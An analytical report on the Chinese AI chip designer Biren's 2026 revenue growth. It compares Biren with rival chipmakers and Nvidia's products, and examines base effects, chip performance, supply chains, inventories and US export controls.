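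Morningstar considered the shares too expensive even after the autumn fall. In early November it had warned that Chinese AI chip shares might be overvalued, according to 中金在线's *晨星：腾讯控股(00700)及阿里巴巴-W(09988)为长期AI投资首选 中国AI芯片股估值或偏高* (2026). It argued that chipmakers were benefiting from AI spending, but that internet companies such as Tencent and Alibaba might gain most in the long run. A month later it called the shares of Chinese AI chip designers "grossly overvalued" and judged that the companies had no lasting advantage over competitors. It expected the number of chips Biren sold to grow by only 7% a year between 2030 and 2035, about half the rate it forecast for the market.

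## How other Chinese chipmakers fared

Seven Chinese AI chip designers, including Biren, increased their revenue by between 45% and 1,998% in the first half of 2026, but their sales took off in different quarters. If a common cause such as the loss of Nvidia's chips had raised demand for Chinese ones, their sales should have risen at about the same time. Some companies whose products do not replace Nvidia's restricted chips grew just as fast.

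### Growth rates and gains in yuan

Biren had by far the highest growth rate of the seven but only the third-largest gain in revenue.

| Company | Revenue, January–June 2026 (RMB million) | Growth on a year earlier | Gain (RMB million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hygon | 9,099 | 67% | 3,635 |
| Cambricon | 5,996 | 108% | 3,115 |
| Biren | 1,236 | 1,998% | 1,177 |
| Moore Threads | 1,736 | 147% | 1,034 |
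| Enflame (forecast) | 1,060–1,150 | 259–289% | 760–850 |
| Iluvatar CoreX | 946 | 192% | 621 |
| MetaX | 1,324 | 45% | 409 |

Chi reported the revenue of Cambricon and Moore Threads. MetaX's figures come from the summary of its half-year report (沐曦股份, *2026年半年度报告摘要*, 2026). Figures for Iluvatar CoreX, also known as Tianshu Zhixin, come from its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). The Enflame row shows the company's own forecast, as reported by the Global Times.

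Hygon's revenue rose 67%, according to DIGITIMES's *China AI chip demand lifts Hygon revenue 67%, Sugon profit 34%*. Only part of that gain came from AI accelerators, because Hygon also sells central processors. Its first-half revenue can be calculated by subtracting the third-quarter figure from the nine-month figure in 中国证券报's *国产AI芯片龙头，业绩同比增长147%，存货超百亿元* (2026).

The table leaves out Huawei, the largest Chinese supplier, because it does not report its AI chip sales separately. It also leaves out Kunlunxin, Baidu's chip business, which makes chips partly for Baidu itself. The missing companies may have gained more than all the companies in the table combined.

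In yuan, Biren's revenue rose slightly more than Moore Threads' and well under half as much as Cambricon's. Its growth rate was still about 14 times Moore Threads' and 18 times Cambricon's, because its revenue in the first half of 2025 was only RMB59 million, compared with RMB702 million for Moore Threads and RMB2,881 million for Cambricon. The same gain would have been a 168% rise from Moore Threads' starting figure and a 41% rise from Cambricon's.

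Two other Chinese chipmakers also reported quarterly revenue growth above 1,000%. Enflame's revenue rose by 1,475% in the first quarter of 2026, according to Chi, but the company expected growth of less than 300% for the half-year. Moore Threads reported a rise of 1,774% for the third quarter, to RMB1,552 million. This was 18.7 times its revenue in the same quarter of 2025 (卜, *摩尔线程Q3营收同比增长1773.9%，归母净利润4926万元扭亏为盈*), which works out at only about RMB83 million. Chinese GPU companies evidently have very weak quarters from time to time, followed by enormous growth rates a year later.

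Together, the seven companies increased their revenue by about RMB10.8 billion. Nvidia had expected to sell about five times that amount in H20 chips in a single quarter of 2025. Even if the whole increase came from former Nvidia customers, it replaced only a small part of the sales Nvidia lost, so Biren could grow without taking orders from the other six.

### Cambricon's earlier surge

Cambricon's revenue grew even faster in the first half of 2025 than Biren's did a year later. Yeo and Li (2025), in *China AI chip leader Cambricon sees record earnings boost from DeepSeek*, reported a roughly 44-fold rise. They attributed it to the AI boom that followed the success of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and to the Chinese government's encouragement of homegrown technology. The authorities had urged local agencies to use Chinese chips because of security concerns and uncertainty over American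 export controls. An investment manager told Yeo and Li that Cambricon's growth was "far from temporary".

The growth rate was temporary, but the growth was not.

| Period | Revenue (RMB million) | Same period a year earlier | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | 2,881 | about 65 | about 4,300% |
| January–September 2025 | 4,607 | 185 | 2,386% |
| All of 2025 | 6,497 | 1,174 | 453% |
| January–June 2026 | 5,996 | 2,881 | 108% |
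| January–September 2026 | 9,526 | 4,607 | 107% |

Quartr's *Cambricon Technologies (688256) Q3 2025 earnings summary* gives the nine-month growth rate for 2025, and the company's annual report, *2025年年度报告* (寒武纪, 2026), gives the annual figures. *AI芯片需求持续释放，寒武纪Q3营收同比增长104.47%，净利润增147.74%*, by 李, gives the figures for the first nine months of 2026.

Cambricon's revenue growth rate fell from about 4,300% in the first half of 2025 to 108% in the first half of 2026, while its gain in yuan rose from about RMB2.8 billion to RMB3.1 billion. The rate fell only because the previous year's revenue, against which growth is measured, was much larger. To repeat a 44-fold rise, Cambricon would have needed revenue of about RMB127 billion in six months.

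Biren's growth rate will fall for the same reason. Another rise of 1,998% would take its revenue to RMB25.9 billion in the first half of 2027, about 12 times its revenue for the full year to June 2026. If revenue instead rose by RMB1,177 million again, the growth rate would be 95%.

Base effects don't show whether Biren will add that much. Cambricon's example is encouraging, but it is a single case, and people know about it because the company succeeded. Cambricon also made a net profit of RMB2.3 billion in the first half of 2026, while Biren was still losing money.

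Li's *MetaX's 404% revenue surge powers a US$547M GPU IPO drive in Shanghai* reported that MetaX's revenue rose by 404.51% in the first half of 2025. In the first half of 2026 it rose by 45%, and the gain in yuan also shrank, from about RMB734 million to RMB409 million. MetaX then expected growth of between 279% and 455% for the third quarter of 2026, according to 郑 (2026), in *寒武纪前三季度营收净利润双双翻倍，营收95亿元、存货116亿元*. So a company's growth rate is almost certain to fall after a surge, but its sales may then rise faster or more slowly than before.

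Growth of about 100% may last for some time. Cambricon has set a target of at least RMB100 billion in total revenue from 2026 to 2028, 郑 reported. To reach that, it would have to slightly more than double its sales in each of the next two years if its revenue in the fourth quarter of 2026 only matches the third quarter's. The target is meant for judging the company's performance, and it may prove far too ambitious.

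Cambricon's surge also started too early for the H20 ban to have caused it. The 华泰证券 broker's note *Inventory Levels on the Rise, Focus on New Product Iterations* (2026) puts Cambricon's revenue for the fourth quarter of 2025 at RMB1,890 million, up 91% from a year earlier. Its revenue in the fourth quarter of 2024 was therefore about RMB990 million, more than five times its revenue for the previous nine months combined. At the time, customers in China could still buy the H20, and DeepSeek had not yet released the model that made it famous in January 2025. The bans on Nvidia's better chips may have contributed, as may the official advice against the H20 that Bloomberg reported in September 2024.

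A few large customers may explain the sudden jump. TrendForce's *China's AI Chip Makers Make Waves* cites a report that ByteDance is Cambricon's largest customer and has ordered 200,000 chips in advance. A customer that large can change a chip designer's revenue within a quarter, as five new customers did at Biren.

### Companies that do not replace Nvidia's chips

If the loss of Nvidia's data-centre chips was the main reason for the growth, as the press reported, Chinese technology companies that don't sell accelerators should have grown much less. Their results are a rough check on that explanation.

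Axera, which makes chips that run AI inside devices and cars, had revenue of RMB402 million in the first half of 2026, up 181.8%, according to Gasgoo's *Axera H1 Revenue Up 182%, Edge AI and Smart Driving Surge* (2026). It grew faster than Cambricon and Moore Threads. Black Sesame, whose chips go into cars and robots, grew by 81.3% to RMB458 million. Internet Info Agency's *Black Sesame Intelligence Reports H1 2026 Revenue of RMB 458 Million* (2026) notes that it also completed a takeover in that half, so some of the growth may have come from the acquired company. Novosense makes analogue chips, which handle signals such as voltages. According to Bamboo Works' *Novosense swings back to the black*, it expected revenue growth of 66.7%, about the same as Hygon's.

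Companies elsewhere in the AI supply chain grew as well. Revenue at Han's CNC, which sells machines for making circuit boards, rose by 109%, nearly the same rate as Cambricon's. Wallstreetcn's *Han's CNC H1 Revenue Surges 109.29% YoY, Net Profit Jumps 263.45%* (2026) attributes this to demand for the boards in AI servers and fast optical equipment. Some of those servers probably contain Nvidia chips. MiniMax, which uses computing power to develop and sell AI models, increased its revenue by 283%, according to The Standard's *China's MiniMax sees revenue nearly quadruple in first half*.

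Chinese companies in general grew much more slowly. Revenue at the 2,318 companies on the Shanghai Stock Exchange rose by 6.3% in the same half, according to the exchange's *New Growth Drivers, Optimized Structure and Stronger Performance* (2026). Companies connected with chips or AI clearly had some advantage. But their sales could double even where no American rival had disappeared, so rising demand might explain much of the growth at Cambricon or Moore Threads.

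The comparison is too crude to support a stronger conclusion. Axera and Black Sesame are small enough that a few contracts can double their sales. The Chinese government has been promoting many kinds of domestic chips, so companies outside the accelerator business may have benefited from the same policy. Subsidies, new products and the AI boom also coincided. Moore Threads, for example, was selling its new MTT S5000, and MetaX had just begun volume sales of its C600. Nobody can observe how these products would have sold if the H20 had been freely available.

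The figures also leave out companies that failed. Nearly all of them come from companies that have gone public or were preparing to, which chip designers usually do when their business is growing. Designers that ran out of money in 2025 published no results for 2026. Averaging the survivors' results therefore overstates how much Nvidia's absence, or any other factor, helped Chinese chipmakers as a group.

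A comparison within one company avoids some of these problems. Iluvatar CoreX sells both training and inference chips, so government support and the company's reputation affect both. Its inference chip revenue rose by 651.8%, while its training chip revenue rose by 38%. The H20 was mainly useful for inference, so we would expect this pattern if customers were replacing it. However, Iluvatar CoreX gave two other reasons, a surge in demand for inference and strong sales of an improved chip. Biren's experience also seems to have been different, since it credited its training products for the rise in its gross margin from early 2025.

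Like Biren, these rivals did not name export controls when they explained their growth. Moore Threads cited strong demand for computing power and customers' approval of the MTT S5000, according to 每日经济新闻's *摩尔线程：第三季度净利润为4926.04万元 同比环比均扭亏为盈* (2026). Cambricon credited its efforts to expand its market and support AI applications. Iluvatar CoreX mentioned "domestic substitution", but only as a future opportunity. Biren's omission thus seems normal for the industry, which makes it even weaker evidence about the cause of its growth than it would be on its own.

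### Prices and bargaining power

Rivals' prices give mixed evidence on whether Nvidia's absence left buyers desperate. Iluvatar CoreX charged more for its training and inference chips, which it attributed to better products, and its margin rose on both. But its overall GPGPU margin fell from 50.3% to 43.9% because the less profitable inference chips made up a larger share of sales. A similar shift in sales could explain some of the fall in Biren's margin.

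Iluvatar CoreX also sold server components to certain customers for RMB14.8 million and lost RMB171 million on them. The company said it accepted the loss to support long-term relationships. It probably wouldn't have needed to do this if those customers had no other suppliers. The cheap components may have been a hidden discount on the chips. If so, the higher chip prices overstate what those customers effectively paid for them. With the components included, the GPGPU margin would have been about 25%.

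Moore Threads' gross margin fell as well, from 61.87% in the first nine months of 2025 to 53.71% a year later. 卜 suggested several possible reasons, including supply costs, pricing and a different mix of products or customers, but the company's accounts do not separate their effects.

Cambricon is the exception. Its margin was 54.8% in late 2025, and in October 2026 the company said margins were still high and stable. Higher prices for memory and other materials therefore did not hurt every Chinese chip designer equally. Cambricon's RMB4.9 billion of inventory at the start of 2026 may have protected it from some of the price rises, and its position as a preferred supplier may also have helped. Biren's margin of 42.7% looks more like that of a company with less choice of customers, which fits Morningstar's description of it as a secondary supplier.

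The small advance payments Biren received are weaker evidence of this than they first appear, because Cambricon, the strongest of these companies, evidently did not make most buyers pay early either. Its contract liabilities, which are mostly money customers have paid for goods they have not yet received, were RMB188 million in June 2026, according to 中国证券报. That was 3% of its half-year revenue, compared with 6% at Biren.

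Several other Chinese chipmakers also had to spend heavily before they could sell. Moore Threads' operations used RMB3.3 billion more cash than they brought in over the first nine months of 2026, and its inventory grew by RMB2.0 billion, according to 上海证券报's *单季扣非净利润转正 境内外机构加仓国产GPU龙头* (2026). The company linked the spending to larger production and strategic stockpiling. Biren's large prepayments to suppliers that year were therefore part of a wider rush for components.

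### How much of the growth was particular to Biren

Four of the companies have published enough figures to compare their revenue in the first half of 2026 with half of their 2025 revenue. By that measure, Biren's revenue grew 139%.

| Revenue (RMB million) | January–June 2025 | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 | Change on average half of 2025 | Change on preceding half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
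| Cambricon | 2,881 | 3,616 | 5,996 | +85% | +66% |
| Moore Threads | 702 | 804 | 1,736 | +131% | +116% |
| Enflame | 296 | 694 | 1,060–1,150 | +114% to +132% | +53% to +66% |
| Biren | 59 | 976 | 1,236 | +139% | +27% |

On this measure, Biren's 2.4-fold growth was almost the same as that of Moore Threads and Enflame, so a shared cause could explain it. None of the other three companies had anything close to the factor of 8.8 that came from Biren's weak first half of 2025. Enflame's equivalent factor was 1.7, and the other two had factors of about 1.1.

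Biren still grew faster than Cambricon over the twelve months to June 2026, with revenue up 520% compared with about 140%. Cambricon's revenue had already jumped in late 2024, so its growth was measured against a much stronger previous twelve months. Biren made a similar jump later and from a smaller size.

The timing of that jump is the hardest part to attribute to a shared cause. In the second half of 2025, when Biren's sales rose steeply, Enflame's more than doubled, but Cambricon's rose by only 26% and Moore Threads' by 15%. In the third quarter, Cambricon's revenue fell 2% from the second quarter. MetaX's was about RMB321 million, less than its average for the previous two quarters, and Moore Threads had the very weak quarter that later became the base for its 1,774% growth rate.

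This could still fit the press explanation, because customers needed months to replace the H20. Moore Threads' revenue recovered to about RMB720 million in the fourth quarter, and Cambricon's rose by 53% in the first quarter of 2026. But Cambricon already had large customers and a proven product, so it should have been among the first to benefit. Limited manufacturing capacity may have prevented that, in which case some of its would-be customers may have gone to Biren.

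Biren also grew more slowly than the other three during the general rise in early 2026, the same months that the 2,000% figure describes. Its revenue rose by 27% on the preceding half, about half the lower end of Enflame's range and less than a quarter of Moore Threads' rate. This comparison is unfavorable to Biren because its preceding half was so strong.

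## The chips: how they perform and who can make them

The accelerators Biren sold in the first half of 2026 belong to a chip family it first presented in 2022, when it expected TSMC to make the chips. American export controls disrupted that plan within months. By 2025 Biren had a Chinese supply chain, and that August it began mass-producing the BR166, its most powerful chip so far. Sales of the BR166 surged in the first half of 2026, so the new chip may explain part of the revenue growth that the press attributed to Nvidia's absence.

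### The BR100 and the loss of TSMC

The BR100 was an ambitious first chip for a company less than three years old. It had 77 billion transistors on two pieces of silicon, or dies, totalling 1,074 square millimetres, according to Biren Technology's slides from Hot Chips, a processor design conference. AIwire (2022) reported that TSMC would make it on its 7-nanometre process. The design also used TSMC's CoWoS packaging, according to SiliconANGLE. This method places the dies and their memory side by side on a silicon base with very dense wiring.

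Biren gave the chip's top speed as 1,024 trillion operations per second in BF16, a 16-bit number format common in AI training. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Biren's New GPUs Have 77 Billion Transistors* listed 312 trillion for Nvidia's A100 and about 1,000 trillion for the newer H100. By these figures, Biren had matched the H100, Nvidia's best chip, with an older manufacturing process and less power (550 watts against 700).

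HotHardware's *Chinese Chip Company Releases 77 Billion Transistor BR100 GPU* called the announcement "basically a paper launch", because Biren had apparently not demonstrated the chip in public. Chips and Cheese's *Hot Chips 34* (2022), an analysis of the published design, found that Biren's advertised speed of 256 trillion operations a second on 32-bit numbers was easy to misread. It looked far better than the H100's 60 trillion, but the BR100's general-purpose units could manage only about 16 trillion. The advertised speed must apply to its matrix units, which do little except multiply matrices (tables of numbers). That multiplication is most of the work in an AI model, so the slower general-purpose units matter more for other scientific computing.

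The smaller BR104, which has half the BR100's computing speed and memory, did appear in a public test in September 2022. The test was MLPerf, a set of benchmarks that chip companies run on their own machines under common rules. Biren says its chips came first among products already in production on two inference tasks, one with the language model BERT and one with the image classifier ResNet50. That category excluded Nvidia's H100, which Nvidia had entered as a preview product. Both models are tiny by today's standards. BERT takes up less than 1 gigabyte (GB), so the test showed little about how Biren's chips would run a model that fills their memory.

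The first American controls on AI chips came a month later. That October, Bloomberg reported that TSMC had suspended production for Biren while working out whether the rule applied. In November the Financial Times reported that Biren had cut the link speed listed on its website from 640 to 576 GB a second, just below the limit of 600. The difference equals one of the BR100's eight 64-GB channels, so Biren may have needed only to switch one off. Slowing the links was an easier way to escape the rule than lowering the chip's processing score, which was 16,384, more than three times the threshold of 4,800. Nvidia got the A800 past the same rule in a similar way.

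Slower links were enough only until October 2023, when the US also put Biren on the Entity List. The listing covers eight companies in the group, and officials refuse licences by default. Biren could keep using controlled goods it already owned but could not buy more or get updated versions.

Tom's Hardware linked the listing to a loss of RMB108.7 million that year. This was a special charge on certain assets and only part of Biren's total 2023 loss of RMB1,744 million, but it was large for a company with revenue of RMB62 million. Biren has since said that it found Chinese suppliers for the affected goods or developed its own replacements, and that its chips' performance did not suffer materially. Biren has an interest in saying so, and it has published no test of the same chip before and after the change.

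### The chips on sale

Biren began mass production of the BR106 in January 2023, three months after the reported TSMC halt. The BR110, a smaller chip for robots and industrial computers, followed in October 2024. The BR166 combines two BR106 dies and four memory components in one package, giving it twice the computing speed and memory of a BR106. Biren started making BR166 modules for large servers in August 2025 and a plug-in card in December.

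The BR166 closely resembles the BR100. Both have four memory components and two dies that exchange data at 896 GB a second. Biren may have changed the speed, the memory or the layout when it changed suppliers, but it was evidently still selling its first-generation design four years after presenting it.

Biren has published the number of chips it sold up to June 2025.

| Period | BR106 sold | BR110 sold | Revenue per chip (RMB) |
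|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 590 | 0 | about 105,000 |
| 2024 | 9,344 | 298 | about 35,000 |
| January–June 2025 | 2,216 | 22 | about 26,000 |

Revenue per chip is only a rough guide to prices, because some customers bought bare cards and others bought servers with custom software. Even so, revenue makes the first half of 2025 look weaker than it was. Biren sold nearly four times as many chips as in the first half of 2024, but revenue rose by only half, partly because many of the chips went into the cheap 106C card.

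Peddie's estimate that Biren sold 13,100 chips in all of 2025 is the only sales figure that covers the second half of the year. If it is right, Biren sold about 10,900 of those chips after June, at roughly RMB90,000 each. That is only 20% more chips than in the second half of 2024, but about 2.7 times as much revenue per chip, so most of the revenue growth between those two half-years would have come from selling more expensive products.

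The BR166 is an obvious possible reason for the higher revenue per chip. Biren had sold none by June 2025, and a package with two dies should cost much more than one with a single die. Larger clusters would also raise revenue per chip. Nvidia's absence may still be a cause, since customers may have bought the BR166 only because they couldn't get an H20. But Biren had a better product to sell in the second half of 2025 and would probably have earned more from it even if Nvidia's chips had been available. The estimate of 13,100 is uncertain, and if the true number is higher, sales volume explains more of the growth.

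### Comparison with Nvidia's H20 and H200

Three figures largely determine how useful an accelerator is for a large AI model. The computing rate is how many operations it can do each second. Memory size limits how large a model it can hold, and memory bandwidth is how much data it can read from that memory each second.

Biren's interim results don't include these figures for the BR106 or BR166, so the table uses the 2022 figures for the BR104 and BR100 as rough stand-ins. The Nvidia figures are from Nvidia's own specifications.

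| | BR104 (2022) | BR100 (2022) | Nvidia H20 | Nvidia H200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 operations per second (trillion) | 512 | 1,024 | 148 | 989 |
| Memory (GB) | 32 | 64 | 96 | 141 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB per second) | 0.82 | 1.64 | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| Power (watts) | 300 | 550 | 400 | 700 |

The BR100 is about seven times as fast as the H20 at arithmetic but reads its memory at 41% of the H20's speed. How much each difference matters depends on the workload.

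Suppose a language model has 25 billion parameters stored in two bytes each, or 50 GB in total. To write one token (a word or part of a word) for a single user, a chip has to read essentially all the parameters. The BR100 can read 1.64 terabytes (TB) a second, which would limit it to 33 tokens a second despite its faster arithmetic. The limit would be 80 for the H20 and 96 for the H200.

In training, by contrast, the chip processes many examples at once, so it uses each parameter many times after reading it. It also reuses parameters this way when a model processes a long prompt before answering. For both kinds of work, the BR100 could in principle be much faster than the H20 and about as fast as the H200. But to reach its top speed, it has to do about 620 operations for every byte it reads, compared with about 210 for the H200 and 37 for the H20. Much real work involves fewer than 620 operations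 per byte, so the BR100 would often run well below its advertised speed.

If Biren's current chips have kept this balance, they are a poor replacement for the H20 for generating text, which the H20 did best. They would suit training better, and Biren credited its cloud training products for the higher gross margin in 2026. Its customers may therefore have been replacing the banned A800 and H800, or buying extra training capacity. This weakens the link between the H20 ban of April 2025 and Biren's sales, though a customer short of computing power may accept a chip that doesn't suit the job well.

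Biren seems to be adapting its software to this balance. It says it has worked with other companies on a system that splits inference between different makes of chip. One group of chips processes the prompts, which takes mostly arithmetic, and another generates the answers, which takes mostly memory bandwidth. Biren did not say which part its own chips perform, but processing prompts would suit them better.

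### Company claims without a baseline

Since the MLPerf entry of 2022, most of the evidence on performance has come from Biren itself. Its most specific claim is about LightSphere, a system that connects Biren's accelerators with light. Electrical signals weaken quickly at high speeds, so copper links work well only over short distances, usually within one rack of machines, while light can connect chips in many racks. LightSphere also uses optical switches to change which chips are directly connected, so the network can be rearranged to suit a particular model.

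Biren Technology reported that LightSphere raised training throughput by more than 30% on typical "mixture of experts" models. These models consist of many smaller networks, and each token passes through only a few of them. The networks sit on different chips, which must exchange a lot of data, so a better connection could plausibly produce a gain that large.

However, Biren did not say whether it compared LightSphere with the same chips on ordinary cables, an older version of its software or another company's system. It also did not give the model's name or size, or the number of chips. If the comparison was with Biren's own chips on a slow network, the 30% gain does not show how they compare with Nvidia's. For example, if an Nvidia cluster were twice as fast as Biren's old system, it would still be about 1.5 times as fast as the improved one.

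Biren also claims that its chips give results as accurate as those from established products. Matching them is an achievement, because small differences in how chips round numbers can build up over weeks of training and spoil the result, but accuracy doesn't indicate speed or cost. Biren said training was significantly faster, but didn't name the rival chip or give a number. A speedup would be much less impressive if the customer had been using the A100 from 2020 than if it had been using an H200.

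Biren also says that clusters of about a thousand of its accelerators achieve 95% of perfect scaling, which would mean that a cluster of 1,024 does the work of about 973 separate ones. Good scaling means that the network and software waste little time, but it doesn't measure how fast each accelerator is. Slower chips can even make good scaling easier to achieve, because they have less data to exchange each second.

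Biren reports that a cluster of this size trained for more than 30 days without interruption and ran for more than five days without a fault. The first period is longer because the software can save its progress and resume after a failure, within five minutes for a model of 100 billion parameters. A customer planning a long training run would care about reliability as much as top speed. However, Biren chose which runs to report and has not published an average failure rate.

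Repeat orders are some outside evidence that the chips work. One technology company tried an initial batch worth about RMB35 million in late 2023, then placed two more orders in April 2024, worth RMB137 million and RMB31 million. Biren said the customer was satisfied with the quality. The customer reordered while the H20, an American alternative, was on sale in China, although it may also have wanted a Chinese supplier for reasons other than performance.

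### Moving software from CUDA

How hard it is to leave CUDA depends on how a customer wrote its software. Many AI developers use PyTorch, which passes each calculation to a library written for the chip in use. If Biren's library supports the same calculations, the program may need few changes.

The harder part is code that engineers wrote directly in CUDA to make a model faster. They have to translate it and often redesign it, because the best way to divide the work depends on the chip's memory and computing units. They then have to check that the model still gives accurate answers and find the cause of any slowdowns. To train a model on many chips, they must also replace the software that exchanges data between the chips.

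BIRENSUPA has its own libraries for matrix arithmetic, neural networks and communication between chips. Biren says its programming model is fully compatible with the industry's standard one. In its annual report, Biren also said it was extending support for Triton and TileLang. Programmers can use these languages to write fast code without tying it to one manufacturer's chips, so wider use of them would make customers less dependent on CUDA.

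AI may also be reducing the work involved in the move. Biren Technology described a system called SUPACODE, in which AI agents analyse a new model, adjust the code for its calculations and look for faults. Biren said this substantially shortened the work but did not say how many hours it saved. The claim is plausible because a computer can check the results of translating and tuning code. Rival chipmakers can use AI in the same way, though, so it may help Biren against Nvidia more than against other Chinese suppliers.

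The work of moving to a new chip depends mostly on the amount of software and much less on the number of chips. A company that trains one family of models on thousands of accelerators can spread that work across all of them. A public computing centre has a harder task because it rents its machines to many customers who each bring their own programs. Biren has worked with several model developers who moved everything from training to inference onto its chips. This is therefore a better sign of lasting demand than installing a cluster that others may not use.

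Biren has spent little of the money from its listing that it set aside for software. By June 2026 it had used HK$157 million of the HK$2,481 million, or 6%, compared with 63% of the HK$1,985 million set aside for developing its current and next chips. Its spending plan runs to 2029, and it also pays programmers from other funds, but the new chips were the more urgent expense.

### Who makes the chips and the memory

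Biren does not name its foundry or state which process it now uses. Jon Peddie Research says all of Biren's manufacturers are in China. This suggests, but does not confirm, that Biren uses SMIC, the country's largest foundry and the best-known Chinese maker of 7-nanometre chips. A chip designed for TSMC's process needs substantial changes before another foundry can make it, and Biren has not said when it made them. Some of its early sales may have used older stock, since its inventories of RMB173.5 million at the end of 2023 exceeded the direct cost of everything it sold in 2024.

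A Chinese foundry would probably produce fewer working chips from each wafer, the silicon disc on which chips are made. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that close to 40% of Huawei's latest AI chips worked, up from about 20% a year earlier. Georgetown University's CSET, a technology and security research centre, found that Huawei had reduced the specifications of its Ascend 910C to those of the older 910B, possibly because of manufacturing problems. Huawei had probably intended the 910C to have twice the 910B's performance, much as Biren's BR166 doubles the BR106.

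Even with a low yield, Biren needs few wafers. If a BR106 die is half the size of the BR100's silicon, about 100 fit on a standard wafer, and a 40% yield leaves 40 that work. Even with two dies per chip, Peddie's estimate of 13,100 chips for 2025 would require fewer than 700 wafers, and his forecast of 106,000 chips in 2028 about 5,300. A large chip factory can process tens of thousands of wafers a month.

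The size of China's chip industry does not by itself limit Biren to its current sales. Biren's growth depends more on whether a foundry will reserve capacity for a small customer when Huawei and others want the same machines. Biren has warned investors that suppliers may put competitors' orders first. It can reduce its losses from faulty chips by switching off the parts that don't work and selling the chips as cheaper products.

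Memory may be harder to get. The BR100 used HBM2E, an older generation of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The leading makers of HBM are SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States. The US government restricted sales of HBM to China in December 2024. Biren described the memory in the BR166 only as DRAM, the broad class that includes HBM, and did not name the manufacturer. Even if Biren buys the memory in China, the seller may be a distributor with a stock of foreign products.

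It is impossible to say how many BR166s Biren can make without knowing where the memory comes from. If Biren depends on HBM bought before the restrictions, production will eventually stop unless it finds a replacement. If a Chinese manufacturer supplies the memory, output can grow with that company's production. Each BR166 package needs four memory components, so at most about 52,000 components would have been enough for all the chips Biren is thought to have sold in 2025.

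Packaging is another possible limit. Biren has to replace TSMC's CoWoS with a similar service in China, and a fault in one component can ruin a package that also contains good dies and expensive memory. If each of the six components had a 98% chance of surviving assembly, about 11% of packages would fail. Biren tries to avoid such losses by running more tests before it cuts the dies from the wafer. It has not published its actual failure rate.

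### Stocks and advance payments

Biren's purchases are a better indication than its revenue of when it prepared for higher sales. Their value is roughly the direct cost of sales plus the increase in inventories.

| RMB million | Direct cost of sales | Increase in inventories | Goods taken in |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | 40.1 | 447.8 | 487.9 |
| July–December 2025 | 437.5 | 348.8 | 786.3 |
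| January–June 2026 | 708.4 | 266.2 | 974.6 |

By this measure, Biren's business doubled between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while its revenue grew 21-fold. Higher memory prices may account for some of the doubling. Supply rose much more steadily than sales because Biren built up inventory in early 2025 and sold from it later.

The same calculation gives about RMB137 million for all of 2024, so Biren took in more than three times as much in the first half of 2025. This supports the view that its expansion began before the H20 ban. Biren may have expanded because customers had already promised orders, because it expected such a ban, or because it was preparing for the BR166.

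Biren's inventories reached RMB1,215 million in June 2026, enough for about ten months at the first half's rate of sales and costs. Its prepayments for inventory and services had risen by 230% to RMB1,534 million. Together, inventories and prepayments could support revenue of up to about RMB4.8 billion at the same gross margin, if all the money went into chips that Biren could sell. But some of it pays for services, and some is probably for products that are not yet on sale.

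These amounts could mean that Biren was preparing for growth, that supplies were scarce, or both. The company emphasised preparation, saying it had secured "ample capacity" at the important stages of production and was getting ready to make its next chips in volume. The rise in inventories fits that account.

The prepayments look more like a response to scarcity. They grew by RMB1,069 million in six months, four times as much as inventories, so Biren was paying for far more goods and services than it had received. A buyer with a choice of suppliers can usually pay on or after delivery. Before its listing, Biren warned that suppliers might demand advance payment or orders it could not cancel. Some suppliers still let Biren pay later, since it owed them RMB329 million in June, but its prepayments were almost five times that amount.

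A shortage of parts did not necessarily hold back Biren's sales in the first half of 2026. The company started the year with inventories of RMB949 million, more than the direct cost of everything it sold in the next six months. But its interim results do not divide the total into raw materials, unfinished products and finished chips, so Biren could still have been short of an essential part such as memory. Large inventories would be a bad sign if they consisted mainly of finished chips waiting for buyers, especially with a new generation about to make them less attractive.

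### The July share sale and the BR20X

Biren raised HK$7.04 billion from a share sale in July, after the half-year ended. It assigned 60% of this, or HK$4.22 billion, to producing and selling its next generation of chips by the end of 2027. That is roughly RMB3.6 billion, about five times the direct cost of everything it sold in the first half of 2026. Another 20% is for research into new technologies, 10% for investments in other companies, and 10% for general expenses.

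Suppliers in the chip industry want to be paid early, which may explain why Biren raised so much money so soon after its listing. At the end of June, it had HK$4.28 billion left from the listing, but most of that was set aside for research over several years. The new money mainly lets Biren reserve manufacturing capacity and components before the products bring in revenue. If the new chips arrive late or sell badly, Biren will have committed a large sum to parts with few other uses.

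The BR20X had not gone on sale when Biren published its results on 28 August 2026. Before its listing, the company said it had finished the chip's architecture and was working on the physical design and test production. In March 2026, it still planned a commercial launch that year. In August it said only that its next-generation products were "on track for launch and production" and gave no date. The BR20X may still be on schedule, but a launch late in the year would leave little time for customers to test the chips and for Biren to earn revenue from them in 2026. Biren expects the following generation, the BR30X, in 2028.

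The BR20X should fix some of the current chips' weaknesses. Biren has promised more memory, higher bandwidth and faster links, and the chip will also support the 8-bit and 4-bit number formats FP8 and FP4. Storing a parameter in 8 bits instead of 16 halves the memory it takes up and the time the chip needs to read it. For the model with 25 billion parameters, this would double the maximum speed at which the chip could generate text, even without faster memory. Nvidia's H20 and H200 already support FP8, so adding it would mostly let Biren catch up. Biren has not published the BR20X's computing rate or bandwidth, so any comparison with either Nvidia chip would be guesswork.

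Biren is also designing larger SuperPods around the new chips. At a conference in July 2026, it presented versions with 16, 128 and 1,024 accelerators. The two smaller versions use electrical links, while the largest uses optical parts placed close to the processors, which shortens the electrical path and saves power. Connecting more chips tightly can partly make up for slower individual chips, but the customer then needs more chips, electricity and networking equipment. Biren also needs more of the components that may be scarce.

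### How the controls both help and limit Biren

American export controls hurt Biren at first but later helped it. TSMC halted production of its chips and the US added it to the Entity List before it had significant sales. By the time the US banned the sale of Nvidia's H20 chips to China, Biren had found Chinese suppliers and was building up inventory.

The loss of foreign suppliers may also have made Biren more attractive to some buyers. A public data centre that wants Chinese equipment may prefer a chip made in China to a Chinese-designed chip made by TSMC. Biren promotes its Chinese supply chain for this reason. But the same supply chain probably also means older manufacturing technology, lower yields and less choice of memory.

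Limits on Huawei's output may send customers to Biren, but the two companies may also compete for the same wafers, memory and packaging. Shortages of these can also keep Biren from serving all of those customers. Biren's rising sales and large prepayments are consistent with this, but strong demand for AI chips could produce both even without export controls.

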